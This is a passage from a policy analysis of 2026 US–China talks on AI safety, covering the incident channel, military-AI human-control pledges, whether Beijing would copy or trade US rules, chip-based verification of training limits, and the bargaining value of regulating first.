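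Trump said that Xi liked the new term for AI, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name makes little difference to a dialogue, but an agreement on limits would have to define which models it covered, because Trump uses the term for all AI while many researchers reserve it for future systems far more capable than people.

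Neither text requires either government to regulate anything. Berkowitz notes that they don't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would have to report. Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a country in the lead doesn't open up to its rival, and estimated the American lead at a year or more, longer than most measurements show.

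On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

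Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he announced they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of what these would contain or when they would apply.

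Bessent said in a television interview on 20 November that the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The narrower version probably wouldn't cover a single drone choosing a target, though the broader one might. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

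| Subject | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September | What the talks must produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | Which incidents count and what to report |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November | Whether China has agreed to specific exchanges |
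| Coordination on safety risks | Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks, 19 November | Any specific duty |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's spoken remarks, 20 November | Content, timing and enforcement |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Which decisions, and how to check |

The written commitments are therefore to talk and to warn. The spoken commitments go further, but they come from American officials, and none concerns the speed of development.

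### Copying American rules

China could adopt similar rules without a deal. It has borrowed foreign law before, and its 2021 personal data law resembles the European Union's data protection regulation. But on AI, Beijing has often moved first. When it wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and fake media, the United States had no comparable federal law to copy.

The American response to Mythos was a partial test of whether Beijing would copy US rules. After the White House began to control frontier releases informally, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot Kimi K3, apparently without close government scrutiny. However, a week after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, a Chinese vice minister, Zhou Haibing, said China would explore cooperation on AI oversight. In July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, as ChinaTalk recounts.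 Chinese officials were clearly paying attention, but there is little sign that they copied the American system.

A statute might have more influence than informal pressure. It would set out procedures that Chinese officials could adapt, and those who already favoured stricter rules could cite it to answer the objection that such rules would put Chinese companies at a disadvantage.

A testing requirement would be the easiest US rule for Beijing to copy, since the Cyberspace Administration of China already assesses chatbots and could add tests of hacking ability. A cap on training compute would need new inspectors and would hold back an industry that already has too few chips. Copying US rules is therefore more likely to delay Chinese releases than to slow Chinese research.

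### Trading limits with Washington

In a negotiated exchange, each government would accept limits because the other did. The 2026 talks provide a forum for this, and the leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is a much easier subject for them than AI and chip controls.

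Beijing would most likely ask for access to chips in return. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that Washington needed to address the "negative factors" it had introduced, a remark the article placed after its description of the November chip rule. If the United States offered advanced chips, it could speed up the developers it wanted to slow. Older chips might not persuade Beijing, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy. Bessent also expects the restrictions to stay.

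The November rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still asked for cooperation on safety three days later. Beijing seems willing to talk while the controls remain, though it may demand more before it accepts limits.

### Verification

Each government would also need to know whether the other was keeping its promises. Rules on release are the easiest to check. If China promised to hold back open-weight models with dangerous hacking capabilities, American examiners could download each newly released model and test it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But they could not tell whether a Chinese ministry was using a stronger version in private.

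Training limits are harder to verify because inspectors must know what chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat short pieces of the training to check that the record was true and that it explained the saved copies. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

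Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examined *n* chips would have a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of finding at least one used in the run, or about 95% for 300 chips. This assumes that a chip's records reveal the run even if the chip is doing something else on the day of the inspection.

Random checks can't find chips that nobody has registered. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese compute at the end of 2025 differ by the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s. A secret project with 100,000 would account for only about an eighth of that difference. Satellite pictures wouldn't settle the matter, as ChinaTalk notes, because they don't show which chips a data centre contains.

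American export controls make it harder to compile an accurate register of chips. If a Chinese company declared smuggled chips, it would reveal how it got them and could lose its suppliers, so an agreement might need an amnesty. Beijing is also suspicious of monitoring devices in foreign hardware. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any.

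Researchers may be harder to hide than chips. Irene Zhang notes that China has few leading AI researchers, that they know one another and that many have worked abroad. If a group of them stopped publishing and disappeared from their companies, colleagues would probably notice. But this would only raise suspicion, and a US president would need better evidence before accusing Beijing of breaking an agreement.

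### A Chinese model that frightens Beijing

Chinese leaders might also regulate because one of their own companies built something dangerous. China reacted this way in biology after He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. A court jailed him, and the government made such work a crime.

ChinaTalk's writers imagined how Beijing would treat a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In one scenario, the developer publishes it without restrictions. In another, ministries and large companies get access months before the public. In the third, the state keeps the full model to itself and lets the developer release a weakened version. Schneider put the chance that Beijing would restrict the model in either of the last two ways at 80%, Lily Ottinger at 65% and Zakaria at 55%. Irene Zhang thought the secret model was the most likely outcome, at 45%. These are informed guesses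 about fictional events, but even the unrestricted scenario ends with Beijing licensing later models according to their hacking ability.

Mythos had a similar effect in Washington. Zakaria points out that Chinese state companies have notoriously weak cybersecurity. Schneider thinks a leak of embarrassing secrets could alarm China's leadership more than an ordinary cyberattack would. However, Ottinger says the Chinese government already collects large numbers of unknown software flaws and doesn't currently see such models as a threat at home.

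A frightened government might restrict access to a model without slowing its development. In the secret-model scenario, the state uses the model to hack other countries and persuades other laboratories to give computing power to the company that built it, which could speed up the most advanced work. American officials who wanted Beijing to take AI more seriously might then face a more secretive and better-funded Chinese programme.

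American restraint could still influence when China releases its models. In the scenario where ministries get early access to a model, Chinese officials keep delaying its public release because nobody wants to take the blame for an attack. They approve it when they see American models pulling further ahead. If American companies were moving more slowly, those officials would feel less pressure to release the model.

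### The case that Beijing would use the opening

NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying that "China won't pause". Several facts support him. Beijing has set national targets for spreading AI through the economy, Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to hope to take the lead, and no Chinese official has publicly offered to limit training.

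In the same article, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank, said China is committed to leading in AI because it would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". His statement supports Bessent's prediction, but it also suggests that fear of American dominance drives part of the Chinese effort, and binding American limits might reduce that fear. Gao does not speak for the government.

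Beijing could also adopt rules while still using US restrictions to gain ground. It might require a safety test that Chinese companies could easily pass, or keep its best models from foreigners while training continued at full speed. Either would count as reciprocal regulation that diplomats could announce, but it would not slow Chinese research.

### Bargaining power

People who want a deal disagree about whether the United States should regulate before or after it gets one. Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On this view, a rule that shortens the American lead weakens the American negotiating position. A rule already in force is also hard to trade for concessions, because Beijing would benefit from American restraint without giving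 anything in return.

Trump's comment that the leader doesn't open up to its rival suggests a problem with waiting for a large US lead before negotiating. Such a lead may give Beijing a reason to talk, but it gives Washington less reason to offer anything. Each government is most willing to accept limits when it fears falling behind, and the two are unlikely to fear that equally at the same time.

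Domestic law could also make American promises more believable. Under the current voluntary arrangements, Trump can't guarantee that every American developer will wait. A president with a licensing statute could promise that, and would have trained examiners and a legal definition of the models it covers. A binding law would also partly reduce Chinese suspicion that no American company would slow down.

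Whether the United States gains more by acting first or by waiting for a deal depends on the rule. Let *v* be a rule's value to the United States if China does nothing, *m* the extra value if China matches it, *p* the chance of a deal if Washington waits, and *q* the chance that China follows if Washington acts first. Waiting is worth *p*(*v* + *m*), and acting first is worth *v* + *qm*.

Suppose a testing rule is worth 1 on its own (*v* = 1) and 2 more if China follows (*m* = 2), in arbitrary units. If the chance of a deal is 30%, waiting for one is worth 0.9, while acting first is worth at least 1 even if China never follows. A compute cap might have *v* = −1, because it would use up the US lead, and *m* = 4. Waiting is again worth 0.9, but acting first is better only if the chance that China follows exceeds about 48%, and nothing Beijing has done so far justifies that much confidence.

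Congress could require testing immediately and authorize the president to cap training only if China accepted a similar limit. The president could then offer the cap in negotiations. Beijing would know that the president had the power to impose it, and American developers would not be bound by it if the talks failed. Congress would still have to decide what evidence of Chinese compliance was sufficient, and neither country can yet provide much evidence that it is complying with a limit on training.
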